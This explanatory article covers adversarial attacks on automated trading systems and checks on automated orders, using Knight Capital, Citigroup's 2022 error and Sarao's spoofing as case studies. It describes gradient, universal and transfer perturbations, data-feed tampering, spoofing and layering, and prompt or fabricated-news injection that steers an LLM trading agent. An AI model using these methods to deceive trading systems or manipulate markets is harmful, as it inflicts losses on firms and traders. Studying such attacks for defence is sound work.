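# Adversarial machine learning in financial markets and the vulnerability of fully automated trading systems

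## How automated trading systems work and how their inputs can be attacked

An automated trading system is software that reads market data or news, makes a prediction or decision, and sends orders to buy or sell without a person approving each one. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on programs that learn from data, particularly through inputs designed to produce a wrong output. Trading systems can be targets for these attacks because they act on information from other people, some of whom could profit if the systems trade badly.

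Regulators work with a wider term, algorithmic trading. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), in its glossary entry *algorithmic trading*, defines it as trading in which an algorithm sets individual parameters of an order (whether to send it, when, at what price, in what quantity) with limited or no human intervention. The definition excludes software that only routes orders or processes trades afterwards. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) reads the matching definition in the EU's MiFID II directive broadly. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026), almost any role an algorithm plays beyond routing can qualify. A tool that splits a fund manager's large order into small pieces over an afternoon therefore counts, even though a person decided to buy.

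High-frequency trading is the fastest form of automated trading. The FCA defines a *high-frequency algorithmic trading technique* as one that uses equipment to reduce delays, such as computers housed beside the exchange's own, handles individual orders without human intervention, and sends messages at a high rate during the day. In trading agents, a more recent development, a large language model (the type of program behind chatbots) reads market data and text and decides what to trade. These agents suit slower decisions because a language model takes far longer to write an analysis than a high-frequency system has to make a trade. ESMA (2026) included artificial intelligence in its briefing because of the technology's extended use in algorithmic trading.

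### From data feed to order

*Taking Over the Stock Market* (Nehemya, Mathov et al., 2021) targets an automated trading system that gets its data from an online broker. For each minute of trading, the broker's feed supplies a stock's opening, highest, lowest and closing prices and the number of shares traded. The system then preprocesses the latest 25 of these records, reducing 125 raw numbers to 17. It divides the records into five five-minute blocks and computes each block's average price, the spread of prices around that average and the slope of the trend. It then converts the averages into rates of change and adds the hour and the minute.

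The alpha model, the part of the system that predicts price movements, takes the 17 numbers and predicts whether the price will be higher or lower in five minutes. Execution rules convert the prediction into an action (buy, sell or hold) under the firm's risk policy. Any order then goes to a broker, since stock exchanges deal only with trusted members. Pre-trade controls automatically limit the order's size, price or credit before it reaches the market. At the exchange, the order either meets a matching order or waits for one, and the result enters the data that every subscriber receives next.

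Nehemya and colleagues treat the alpha model as the central component of the system, because machine learning now handles prediction while most execution logic still consists of hand-written rules. Those rules act on a prediction whether or not it is correct. Preprocessing offers some protection because some systems discard abnormal jumps in the data, which software bugs and mistaken orders also produce. This gives an attacker a reason to keep each change small.

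Faster systems use more detailed market data. In *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2021) trained models to predict whether a price would rise, fall or stay roughly level ten seconds later, using one minute of data sampled every hundredth of a second (6,000 inputs). The models were right 34% to 37% of the time, against 33% for guessing. That accuracy would be poor for image recognition, but profitable price models typically beat such baselines by only a few percentage points. Because the margin is so small, an attacker would not need to control every prediction to turn a profit into a loss.

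### The limit order book

The raw material of those 6,000 inputs is the limit order book, an exchange's list of unfilled buy and sell orders, arranged by price and number of shares. More than half of the world's markets use one, according to Gould and Bonart (2015), in *Queue Imbalance as a One-Tick-Ahead Price Predictor in a Limit Order Book*. A very small book might look like this:

| Side | Price | Shares waiting |
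|---|---|---|
| Sell | $10.03 | 800 |
| Sell | $10.02 | 500 |
| Buy | $10.00 | 900 |
| Buy | $9.99 | 700 |

The bid is the highest price any buyer offers, here $10.00, and the ask is the lowest price any seller will accept, here $10.02. The spread is the gap between them, two cents, and the mid-price is the point halfway, $10.01. All the orders in the table are limit orders, which have a worst acceptable price and are waiting for a match. Gould and Bonart call an order that is matched on arrival a market order. Suppose a buyer orders 600 shares at up to $10.03. The buyer gets 500 at $10.02 and 100 at $10.03, because trades happen at the prices of the waiting orders. *Empirical Limitations on High Frequency Trading Profitability* (2010) illustrates this rule with an order book for Microsoft shares. The ask then rises to $10.03 and the mid-price to $10.015.

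Two other rules matter to a manipulator. Most exchanges fill the earliest order first when several have the same price, as *Latency and liquidity provision in a limit order book* (2015) explains. A trader can also cancel an order at any time before it trades.

Waiting orders carry information even when nothing trades. Gould and Bonart measured it with the queue imbalance, which compares the number of shares waiting at the bid with the number waiting at the ask:

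imbalance = (bid shares − ask shares) ÷ (bid shares + ask shares)

In the table, the imbalance is (900 − 500) ÷ 1,400, or about 0.29, which is a sign of buying pressure. A study of ten Nasdaq stocks over the whole of 2014 tested whether this number predicts if the mid-price will next rise or fall. It improved on a coin-toss model by about 50% to 60% for low-priced stocks, where the minimum price step of one cent is large relative to the price, and by 10% to 30% for expensive ones.

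If someone adds an order to the original book to sell 1,300 shares at $10.02, the imbalance drops from 0.29 to −0.33, reversing its signal, even though no shares trade and the mid-price stays at $10.01. The new order is queued behind the 500 shares already there, so its owner has some time to cancel before it fills. Placing orders one intends to cancel, to give a false picture of supply or demand, is called spoofing and is illegal in the United States. Goldblum and colleagues describe a spoofer's orders as naive, hand-crafted adversarial perturbations.

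The same order can affect different systems differently. Goldblum and colleagues condensed each snapshot of the order book into a size-weighted average, which weights each listed price by the number of shares waiting at it. For the four rows above, the additional sell order raises that average from about $10.009 to $10.013. Whether a fake sell order looks like a falling or a rising price therefore depends on the preprocessing, which an outsider has to guess.

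### Small changes chosen to do harm

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a model's input, chosen to make its output wrong. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), distinguishes evasion attacks, which apply such changes to the inputs of a model already in use, from poisoning attacks, which corrupt the data or the model during training.

Small input changes can matter even to a model that has learned from noisy prices, because an attacker can choose their directions so that their effects add up. A linear model, for example, multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Suppose it has 6,000 inputs, every weight is 0.01 in size, some positive and some negative, and the attacker can move each input by at most 0.01. Raising the inputs with positive weights and lowering those with negative weights adds 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to the output per input, or 0.6 in total.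 If the directions are random, most of these effects cancel, and the total change typically grows only with the square root of the number of inputs, reaching 0.0001 × √6,000, or about 0.008.

If the system buys when the output is above 0.3 and sells when it is below −0.3, the designed change can move the output from the edge of selling to the edge of buying. The random change can alter the decision only if the output is already very close to a threshold. Random changes would have to move every input by about 0.77 to produce a typical shift of 0.6, and any filter would detect changes that large.

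Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) stated this argument in general form in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If a model has n inputs with weights of average size m, and each input can change by at most ε, the output can change by up to ε × m × n. The possible damage therefore grows with the number of inputs, even if the limit on each input stays the same. In their tests, a network trained to read handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of examples designed to fool it. Training on such examples cut the error to 17.9%, but adding random noise during training left it at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise. A long history of noisy prices is therefore probably weak protection for a trading system.

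Neural networks have no single fixed weight for each input, so gradient-based attacks use the gradient, which gives the rate at which the model's error changes as each input changes from its current value. These attacks move the inputs in the direction that increases the error. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues does this in one step, adding ε to each input or subtracting it according to the sign of the corresponding entry in the gradient. Later methods take many small steps and bring the result back within the size limit after each one.

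The linear argument is incomplete for deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that a network's outputs change much less linearly along the path from an ordinary input to an adversarial one than along a path in a random direction. The figures of 0.6 and 0.008 are exact for a linear model but only a guide for deeper ones, so the case that deep networks are vulnerable rests on experiments.

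Attacks differ in the attacker's goal and knowledge. An untargeted attack aims for any wrong answer, while a targeted attack aims for a specific one, such as "the price will rise". A trader seeking profit will usually want a targeted attack, because betting against a system requires knowing which way it will go. In a white-box setting, the attacker knows the model's internals and can compute the gradient directly. In a black-box setting, the attacker lacks this knowledge but, according to NIST, may be able to submit queries and observe the answers, although a trading firm has no reason to give outsiders that access.

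The usual way around this secrecy is a transfer attack, in which the attacker trains a substitute model, builds the perturbation on it, and uses the result against the unknown target. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to have similar decision boundaries. It is easier in markets because an exchange distributes the same data to everyone, so the attacker can train the substitute on much the same data as the target. NIST classifies attacks by someone who has similar data, or who knows which features the target computes, as gray-box, between white-box and black-box.

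An attacker can use a universal perturbation without knowing the input. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) defines it as one fixed change, below a set size, that alters a classifier's answer on most inputs. The paper's procedure goes through a set of sample images. Whenever the current perturbation fails on an image, the procedure adds the smallest further change that would move that image into another class, then shrinks the total back to the permitted size. It stops once the perturbation succeeds on a large enough share of the samples. On 50,000 images not used to compute them, the perturbations changed between 78% and 94% of the labels, depending on the network. One computed for a network named VGG-19 also changed more than half of the labels in each of five other networks, so a universal perturbation can also serve as a transfer attack.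 Retraining one network on perturbed images helped only a little, since a new perturbation still changed 76% of its labels, down from 94%.

### Where an attacker can get in

The mathematics assumes that the attacker can alter the input. In trading, an attacker can do this in several ways, which require very different resources.

| Entry point | What the attacker changes | Access | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
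| Orders | The public order book | An ordinary trading account | Capital to back the orders; little loss if they never trade |
| Data feed | Prices on their way to the system | Control of a broker, or a break-in at the broker or on the connection | No trading capital, only the cost of the intrusion |
| Public text | News, posts and headlines | A place to publish that the system reads; a hijacked account adds credibility | Often very little |
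| Stored state | Positions, notes or memories that a trading agent saves and reads back | The ability to write to those records, directly or through a connected tool | No trading capital |
| Blockchain transactions | Trades on a public ledger that cryptocurrency bots monitor | An account on that blockchain | Funds for the bait, plus network fees |

Goldblum and colleagues distinguish the capital needed to place an attacking order from the order's cost. To place the 1,300-share sell order above, the trader must own or borrow $13,026 of stock. The order costs nothing if the trader cancels it before it executes, but otherwise the trader has sold the shares.

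Nehemya and colleagues consider three possible attackers on the data feed: an intruder who alters the stream between a broker and one trading system, a dishonest broker, and an intruder who has taken over an honest broker's systems. Tampering at the broker affects every customer who takes its data, rather than just the one at the end of a compromised connection.

Trading systems that use language models can be attacked through the text they read. An attacker can use prompt injection, which is text that tries to replace the model's instructions, or information injection, which is false content that the model uses as evidence while its instructions stay intact. NIST lists indirect prompt injection, in which the model retrieves the hostile text, among the main attacks on generative AI. Attacks through blockchain transactions are unusual because the bait is itself a trade. Many blockchains expose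 transactions before they become final, and bots compete to profit from them, so anyone with an account can submit a transaction as bait.

These sums cover only the deception. To profit from it, the attacker also needs a position that gains when the victim trades, which requires more capital.

### How markets differ from images

Researchers developed most of these methods on photographs, which the attacker can see in full before changing them. A trading model's input is still arriving during the attack, so an attacker would have to know how a one-minute window ends to choose the best orders for its start. The standard solution is a universal perturbation, which the attacker can compute from past data and apply to new data as it arrives. Nehemya and colleagues note that the attacker still does not know what the model would have predicted without the attack, so a change meant to produce "increase"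 might flip a prediction that was already "increase" to "decrease". They therefore built their perturbations on equal numbers of past samples with rising and falling prices.

An altered pixel also stays where the attacker put it, whereas an order may trade, shift the best price or prompt other traders to respond. Goldblum and colleagues wrote a simulation that carries each added order forward through the recorded order book until a trade occurs at its price. The simulation cannot show how other traders would have reacted to the order, because the traders in the recorded data never saw it. Every backtest, a replay of a trading strategy on historical data, has this limitation. An attack on the data feed avoids the problem at first, because it does not affect the real market until the system trades on the false data.

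Markets are easier to attack than cameras in one respect, because an exchange copies an order into its public data exactly. To mislead a camera, an attacker has to alter a physical object, and the change may not survive differences in distance, angle and light. Attackers can also submit orders through the same channel as legitimate traders. However, they have less freedom than they would with pixels, since orders must be for whole shares at permitted prices.

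"Imperceptible" also has a different meaning in trading, where changes must get past anomaly filters and market surveillance rather than a human viewer. A person can still recognise a stop sign in a slightly altered photograph, but nobody can tell from a minute of prices what the forecast should be. Nehemya and colleagues kept their changes to about 0.02% of the share price, or two cents on a $100 stock.

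## Knight Capital in 2012 and the checks on automated orders

A false signal costs a trading firm money only if the resulting order reaches the market. Nobody approves an automated trading system's orders one at a time, and at high speed nobody could, but people do set limits in advance, watch the system's positions and have the power to switch it off. The common claim that automated trading leaves little room for human review is therefore true of single orders but less obviously true of the whole system. The failure of the broker Knight Capital on 1 August 2012 is a good test of the claim, because Knight's staff were watching and had 45 minutes to act. A software error caused the failure, not an attack.

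### How much trading is automated

The clearest figures on automated trading come from futures markets, where people trade contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. Gizmodo's *The Vast Majority of All Futures Trading Is Now Automated* describes a study by the US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), that classified trades in eight of these markets as automated or manual. Automated trades made up at least 70% of the total in every market except livestock, and automation increased over the six years of the study. Among the individual contracts the CFTC (2019) compared over time, automated trading declined in only one, the E-mini Nasdaq 100, which tracks an index of US shares. That contract became more manual even as its volume grew from 134 million to 176 million.

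Figures for shares are older and mostly cover high-frequency trading, which is only part of automated trading. The Congressional Research Service's *High Frequency Trading* (2016) gives estimates of roughly 55% of US share volume and 40% of European volume. It describes high-frequency trades as those that powerful computers execute within microseconds or milliseconds, and notes that US law has no definition. ESMA studied 100 European stocks in May 2013 and found that high-frequency trading made up 24% to 43% of the value traded, depending on the method, according to a law firm's summary, CMS's *ESMA* (2014). The total automated share must have been higher, since it also includes slower programs. A trade group, MMI, told US regulators that its members, who use automated systems, account for about 20% of daily US share volume.

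None of these numbers measures human review. A trader may closely supervise an automated strategy, or manually enter an order that a program recommended.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight

Knight was a US broker whose trading, for itself and its customers, made up about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its router, named SMARS, split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated the failure, and its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces it back nine years. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

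In 2003, Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the router. A counter stopped Power Peg from sending child orders once the parent order was full. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and did not retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would send child orders indefinitely if anything switched it on.

In July 2012, Knight prepared the router for the New York Stock Exchange's new program for retail orders. The new code reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg. Knight installed the code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed the missed server.

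The program began on 1 August. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already full. Another part of Knight's software had recorded that these parent orders were full, but the router never received that information.

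Senior staff saw large positions building up at the open. Their main monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts, did not show each account's limits and lagged when volume was heavy. The account where the positions were building up held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones had come from. Knight had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system, so the router kept trading while technicians looked for the problem. In one attempt to fix it, they made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

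In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion of others short, meaning without owning them. It lost over $460 million on these positions. Other traders were also affected, because in 37 of the stocks Knight accounted for more than half the volume and the price moved by more than 10%.

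Knight had human review, but it was far too slow. The account that was filling up had a $2 million position limit, which Knight had not connected to anything that could block an order. Knight's unwanted positions grew by roughly $2.5 million per second on average, so an automatic stop at that limit could have acted within about a second. Staff had their best opportunity to intervene before the market opened, when they had almost 90 minutes to act on the e-mails.

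### What stands in for a person's approval

The main American safeguard, the SEC's market access rule (Rule 15c3-5), was already in force in 2012. The SEC adopted it in November 2010, six months after that year's Flash Crash. The rule requires any broker with direct access to an exchange to have pre-trade controls that block orders exceeding preset credit or capital limits, both for each customer and for the firm as a whole. The controls must also block apparent duplicates and orders with abnormal prices or sizes. The broker must review the controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

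Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm satisfied the rule, but they had mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that these worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. For example, Knight had a price limit on parent orders, but it did not apply to the 212 orders, which had arrived before the market opened. Comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it would have been more useful. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first enforcement action under the rule.

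The EU technical standard RTS 6 also requires a kill switch, which lets a firm cancel all its unfilled orders at once. According to CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, firms must record and approve any change that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, and retest after making it. Their systems must also withstand twice the volume of messages or trades of the previous six months. Retesting can catch faults like the one Knight introduced when it changed Power Peg in 2005.

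Exchanges also halt trading after a large, rapid price move and can cancel trades at prices clearly out of line with the market. Cancellation helps the firm at fault only to a limited extent, as the size of Knight's loss shows.

Most of these safeguards work only if the order, the firm's total position or the market price looks abnormal. An order based on a manipulated prediction may look normal. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, gave a test trading agent $20,000 of buying power, and fabricated news led it to commit about $16,000 in the attacker's chosen direction. That amount is within the account's credit limit and small enough to trade at the normal market price.

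| Safeguard | What triggers it | Effect on one normal-sized order based on a false prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Price and size limits | An order that is too large or too far from the market price | None |
| Duplicate check | Repeated orders in a short time | None, unless the system keeps repeating the order |
| Credit or capital limit | Total exposure above a preset amount | None at first; limits the damage if the deception continues |
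| Testing before use | Faults that appear under test conditions | None, unless the tests include manipulated data |
| Kill switch | A decision that something is wrong | Cancels the order only if it is still unfilled |
| Trading halt | A large, rapid price move | None, unless many others trade the same way |
| Cancellation of erroneous trades | A price clearly out of line with the market | None |

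A limit on total exposure is probably the most useful of these checks against deception, because it works even if nobody understands why the system is trading badly. It still allows losses up to the limit, so an attacker can cause large losses if the limit is high.

Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million because of false data in October 2011. One of its trading desks mistakenly left test data in use after a weekend disaster drill, and its system generated quotes from that data when trading began on Monday. Knight responded by restricting the system's hours, making it stop quoting after a trade, and adding a line to a checklist, but it still had no way to test whether its systems were relying on stale data. Although no attacker was involved, the incident resembles the data-feed attacks that Nehemya and colleagues studied more closely than the 2012 failure does, because the software was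 working from the wrong prices.

### A trader who clicked OK

Citigroup's London trading arm had an obvious safeguard, a step requiring a person to approve large orders, but it failed on 2 May 2022. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes the events almost minute by minute.

A trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge a client's trade. The order screen had separate boxes for a basket's value and its number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the units box, which created a basket of 349 stock orders worth $444 billion.

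The trader then checked the total in a field that normally multiplied the number of units by the price of the index. The price feed was down, so the software used −1 instead of about $7,684, and the field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see. Other fields displayed the correct value, but the trader did not check them, so the missing price misled a human reviewer much as a false price might mislead a program.

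At 8:56 a box appeared with 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some reported hard blocks, which a trader could not override, and these stopped $248 billion of orders. The rest reported soft blocks, and the trader dismissed all of them with one click. A final box showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK. The orders went to an algorithm designed to sell them in small pieces over the day.

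Automatic controls did more than people to contain the error. The execution system rejected $7 billion of the orders on arrival and suspended others worth $163 billion after they began to trade. It could have suspended more with a lower threshold on the control that paused trading in a stock once its price had moved by 15%. Citigroup had raised that threshold from 5% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and had not reviewed it since.

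The people responsible for monitoring did not stop the orders. The usual team was on scheduled leave, and the desk covering for it did not escalate the 284 alerts about unusually large orders. While the market fell, that desk called colleagues and checked the news to find out why. A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024). That team e-mailed a warning 20 minutes after the trading had ended. The trader was the first to find the mistake, noticing an unexpected position at 9:07 and cancelling the orders at 9:10 after several attempts.

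By then, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, about 24 times the intended amount, and it lost $48 million. An index of European shares outside Britain had fallen by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. The two regulators fined the firm a total of about £61.6 million.

Citigroup's New York desk had blocked baskets above a fixed total value since 2013, and the FCA found that the same control in London would have prevented the incident. Citigroup introduced one shortly afterwards, at $4 billion, and cut its limit on a single stock order from $2 billion to $250 million. These are sensible limits against typing errors, but they would not stop a bad decision of normal size. For example, if false data had led the desk to sell the basket the trader intended, which averaged about $166,000 per stock, neither limit would have blocked the order.

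Human intervention had also gone wrong at Citigroup in May 2018, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority. To move a client's holding, a desk was supposed to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, but the exchange rejected both orders as too large. Staff noticed the rejected purchase, split it in two and submitted 2 million shares of it. They noticed the rejected sale only after the closing auction had ended, and the one-sided purchase cost Citigroup $2.7 million. Staff were acting on incomplete information because their software did not link the two orders or rank alerts by size.

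### AI agents in retail accounts

Until recently, these controls mostly concerned professional firms. Wang and Saxena report that Robinhood, a US retail broker, introduced a trial version of Agentic Trading in 2026. It lets customers connect outside AI agents to their accounts through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that agents use to operate other companies' tools. Interactive Brokers and Public.com later introduced agent trading too.

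"Approval" in these products could mean that a customer authorises an agent once, when connecting it, and then leaves it to trade, or that the customer confirms every order. Wang and Saxena describe agents that trade on customers' behalf and argue that this autonomy removes the human check. Their description implies one-off authorisation, but it is general and does not establish each broker's confirmation rules. Their experiments do not establish those rules either, because they used an agent that the researchers had built themselves.

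Cha Min-ju's article in the Korean newspaper Kookmin Ilbo, *AI 활용 거래 느는데… 주식·코인시장 교란 우려도 고개*, makes a much stronger claim, that AI cannot trade shares or cryptocurrency anywhere in the world without a human's final approval. This is wrong as a general claim, though a particular broker may require confirmation of every order. The same article describes a US service in which the customer sets a level of risk and AI then trades funds automatically, which fits the claim only if choosing a setting once counts as final approval of every later trade. The claim also conflicts with the wider practice of automated trading, which European law defines by its limited or absent human intervention. Wang and Saxena add that public trading interfaces, which let a customer's own software send orders to a broker, allow the same kind of agent to place live trades.

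Language-model agents leave more time for a person to confirm an order than Knight's router did. The router made about 1,500 trades per second, while some of the agents that Wang and Saxena discuss take minutes to make one decision. Leaving the person out is therefore partly a choice by the broker or customer, for convenience or because news loses its trading value quickly. A confirmation step would help most if the person checked the news elsewhere before agreeing, because someone who sees only the agent's summary of a false report has little more information than the agent.

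In the EU, an investment firm's order may still fall under the rules for algorithmic trading even if a person clicks to confirm it. ESMA interprets algorithmic trading broadly, including trading in which people intervene, according to JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*, although ESMA's briefing is not binding.

American policy on retail agents is less settled. Wang and Saxena report that US lawmakers have begun to press the SEC on how it will supervise these agents. The market access rule already applies to customers who direct their own trading through a broker's access to an exchange, so credit and size limits also cover an agent's orders. However, those limits do not detect whether an order is based on false news.

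The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Derivatives Markets* discusses a report that used Knight, whose software was not AI, to argue for human oversight of automated decisions. The report recommended that certain high-speed systems require human approval or supervision above a monetary threshold. A threshold for single orders would probably have missed Knight's trades, which averaged only about 100 shares, but one for the firm's total position could have stopped the router within seconds. Neither would catch a $16,000 order from a deceived retail agent unless the threshold were very low, and people would then have to approve a great many ordinary trades.

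## The 2010 Flash Crash and Navinder Sarao's spoofing

Navinder Sarao traded from his home in London and made about $40 million between 2010 and 2014. He placed large sell orders that he meant to cancel, and other traders and their programs reacted as if the orders were real. He used commercial trading software that programmers had adapted for him, with no machine learning. Limits on order size would not have protected the traders he deceived, because their own orders looked normal.

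US authorities charged Navinder Sarao in 2015, partly over his trading on 6 May 2010, the day of the Flash Crash. US share prices fell by 5% to 6% within minutes that day and recovered almost as quickly. Sarao admitted the CFTC's allegations in 2016, but his admission does not establish how much he contributed to the crash.

### Sell orders that followed the price

Sarao traded the E-mini S&P 500, a futures contract on an index of 500 US shares. One contract is worth $50 times the index, which was nearly $59,000 in early May 2010. Its price moves in ticks of 0.25 index points, each worth $12.50. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) showed everyone how many contracts were on order at the ten best buy prices and the ten best sell prices, but not who had placed the orders.

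The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015) describes Sarao's main technique, known as layering. His program placed four to six large sell orders at once, one tick apart, with the lowest usually three or four ticks above the best ask. Other traders could see these orders, but a buyer would have to buy everything offered at lower prices before reaching them. When the market moved, the program moved all the orders to keep the same distance from the best ask.

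At noon Eastern time on 4 May 2010, for example, the best ask was 1172.50. Within two thousandths of a second, the program placed four orders of 600 contracts each, at 1173.25, 1173.50, 1173.75 and 1174.00. It changed each order's price 152 times over the next 12 minutes, then cancelled all four without selling a contract. Sarao ran the program 31 times that day.

The CFTC compared his layered orders with those of other traders on 12 days:

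| | Sarao's layered orders | Other traders' orders |
|---|---|---|
| Average size | 504 contracts | 7 contracts |
| Average number of changes per order | 161 | Less than 1 |
| Cancelled without any trade | Over 99% | Under 49% (orders of similar size) |

While the program ran, Sarao repeatedly sold contracts and bought them back slightly lower. After switching it off, he bought and then sold as the price recovered, usually for two or three minutes before the next round. On 4 May he bought and sold 65,015 contracts and made $876,823, an average of about $13.50 per contract, or slightly more than one tick.

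In e-mails quoted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Navinder Singh Sarao* (2015), Sarao complained in early 2009 that other traders kept filling his fake orders, which was costing him "a lot of money". He therefore asked for a "cancel if close" function, which would withdraw an order when the price approached it, and for an easy way to vary the size of his orders so that nobody would recognise them.

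### Why trading programs reacted

According to the CFTC, many E-mini traders compared the total numbers of buy and sell orders, many of them with automated systems. Sarao's orders often made up about 20% of the sell side and sometimes as much as 40%. If the rest of the book was evenly balanced, the imbalance formula used by Gould and Bonart, applied to all ten visible prices, would give about −0.11 at 20% and −0.25 at 40%, both of which indicate selling pressure.

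The layered orders would not have affected every program, however. Gould and Bonart's measure excludes orders three ticks from the best price. Another of Sarao's techniques would affect it. He would place an order for 2,000 contracts at the best price, trade on the opposite side and cancel the order within about a second. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash* (2017), found that roughly 500 contracts were usually waiting at the best prices in early May 2010. With 500 on each side, an extra 2,000 on the buy side would raise the imbalance from zero to 0.67.

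One use of this second technique is unusually direct evidence that Sarao deceived a program. On 3 March 2014, he was trying to sell 169 contracts and placed a 2,000-contract buy order one tick below his price. He sold 20 contracts and cancelled the buy order. About four seconds after placing the first buy order, he placed another, and the remaining 149 contracts sold within a thousandth of a second. No person could have reacted that fast, so the buyer was almost certainly a program.

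Sarao could see whether the price moved and adjust his orders accordingly, which made his method a crude black-box attack on all these programs at once.

### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

The main official account of the crash is the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) contains an edited version of its summary. Traders had been nervous all day about Greece's debts. By 2:30 p.m. Eastern time, the value of buy orders waiting in the E-mini book had fallen from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

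At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. It used an algorithm that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took about 20 minutes. The company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts, partly by hand and partly with algorithms that also considered price and time.

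High-frequency traders were probably among the first buyers. They built up a position of about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. Their trading added to the volume, and the fund's algorithm responded to higher volume by selling faster, even though too few buyers were willing to hold the contracts. Volume was therefore a misleading input to the algorithm, although no one had falsified the data.

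The E-mini fell by about 3% in the four minutes from 2:41. High-frequency traders then began passing contracts rapidly among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined position. The price dropped a further 1.7% in about 15 seconds, by which time buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained.

At 2:45:28, the CME's automatic safeguard stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price soon began to recover even though the fund's algorithm kept selling until about 2:51. Trading in individual shares remained disorderly for longer because many automated systems had paused while their owners checked whether the prices were real. Some shares traded at one cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40.

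Kirilenko and colleagues used records of every E-mini trade over four days to examine how traders behaved. They defined high-frequency traders as the 16 most active accounts among those that kept buying and selling while holding small positions. Together, these accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. As the price fell, they traded in the same pattern as on the previous three days, whereas slower market makers changed their behaviour.

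That usual pattern could still add to a fall in price. On 3 to 5 May, the high-frequency traders accounted for 34% of selling into waiting buy orders, but 55% of such selling just before the price dropped. Kirilenko and colleagues concluded in a 2014 draft that these traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it". In the published version, they say only that the traders' pattern of trading did not change, and they make no causal claims about the traders' holdings and the price.

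### How much did Sarao contribute?

The CFTC alleged that Sarao contributed to an extreme order-book imbalance, which contributed to the conditions behind a 3.61% fall between 12:17 and 2:40 p.m. The authorities did not claim that he caused the crash alone. His layered orders, at first 3,000 contracts and later 3,600, were in the book for that whole period and made up 20% to 29% of the sell side. He also placed 135 briefer orders, totalling 32,046 contracts, between 1:33 and 2:45.

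The timing weakens the case for a direct effect. Sarao cancelled the layered orders at 2:40:12, less than a minute before the steepest fall began. On other days, according to the CFTC, the price typically rebounded when he cancelled, but this time it collapsed. He kept placing the briefer orders during the fall, but he usually withdrew such orders within two seconds. Any large effect would therefore probably have been delayed. Two hours of apparent selling pressure could plausibly have driven buyers away before the fall, but this is difficult to prove.

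The order book would have been lopsided even without Sarao's orders. When he cancelled them, his 3,600 contracts almost equalled the entire buy side. If they were also 20% to 29% of the sell side, there were roughly 12,400 to 18,000 contracts for sale. Subtracting his layered orders leaves about 2.4 to 4 times as many contracts for sale as buyers wanted. This calculation doesn't account for any genuine sell orders that others placed, or buy orders they withdrew, in response to his orders.

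Layering was not enough to cause a crash by itself, since Sarao used it on at least 442 trading days. For example, he ran it for more than three and a half hours on 27 April 2010, compared with almost four and a half on 6 May, the day of the crash. He made $879,018 on 6 May, only about $2,000 more than on 4 May, so the crash did not bring him an unusual profit.

In 2010, official accounts emphasised causes other than spoofing. CFTC commissioner Chilton wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit", and pointed to European news, scarce buyers and the fund's sale. The CME announced that it had found no illegal or improper activity in its markets that day, according to Euromoney's *FX news*. This is weak evidence in Sarao's favour, because the CME had itself questioned his orders. On the day of the crash, it reminded him that orders must be genuine, according to Treasury & Risk's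 *Trading abuses go unpunished* (2015).

Kirilenko and colleagues favour an explanation that does not depend on spoofing. Longer-term sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than longer-term buyers bought, while the intermediaries between them never held more than 6,000. However, their data contain only completed trades, so almost all of Sarao's orders are missing and the study cannot test his influence. The CFTC supported its case against Sarao with a report by the economist Terrence Hendershott, according to Lofchie's *CFTC Publishes Appendix to Motion against Nav Sarao*.

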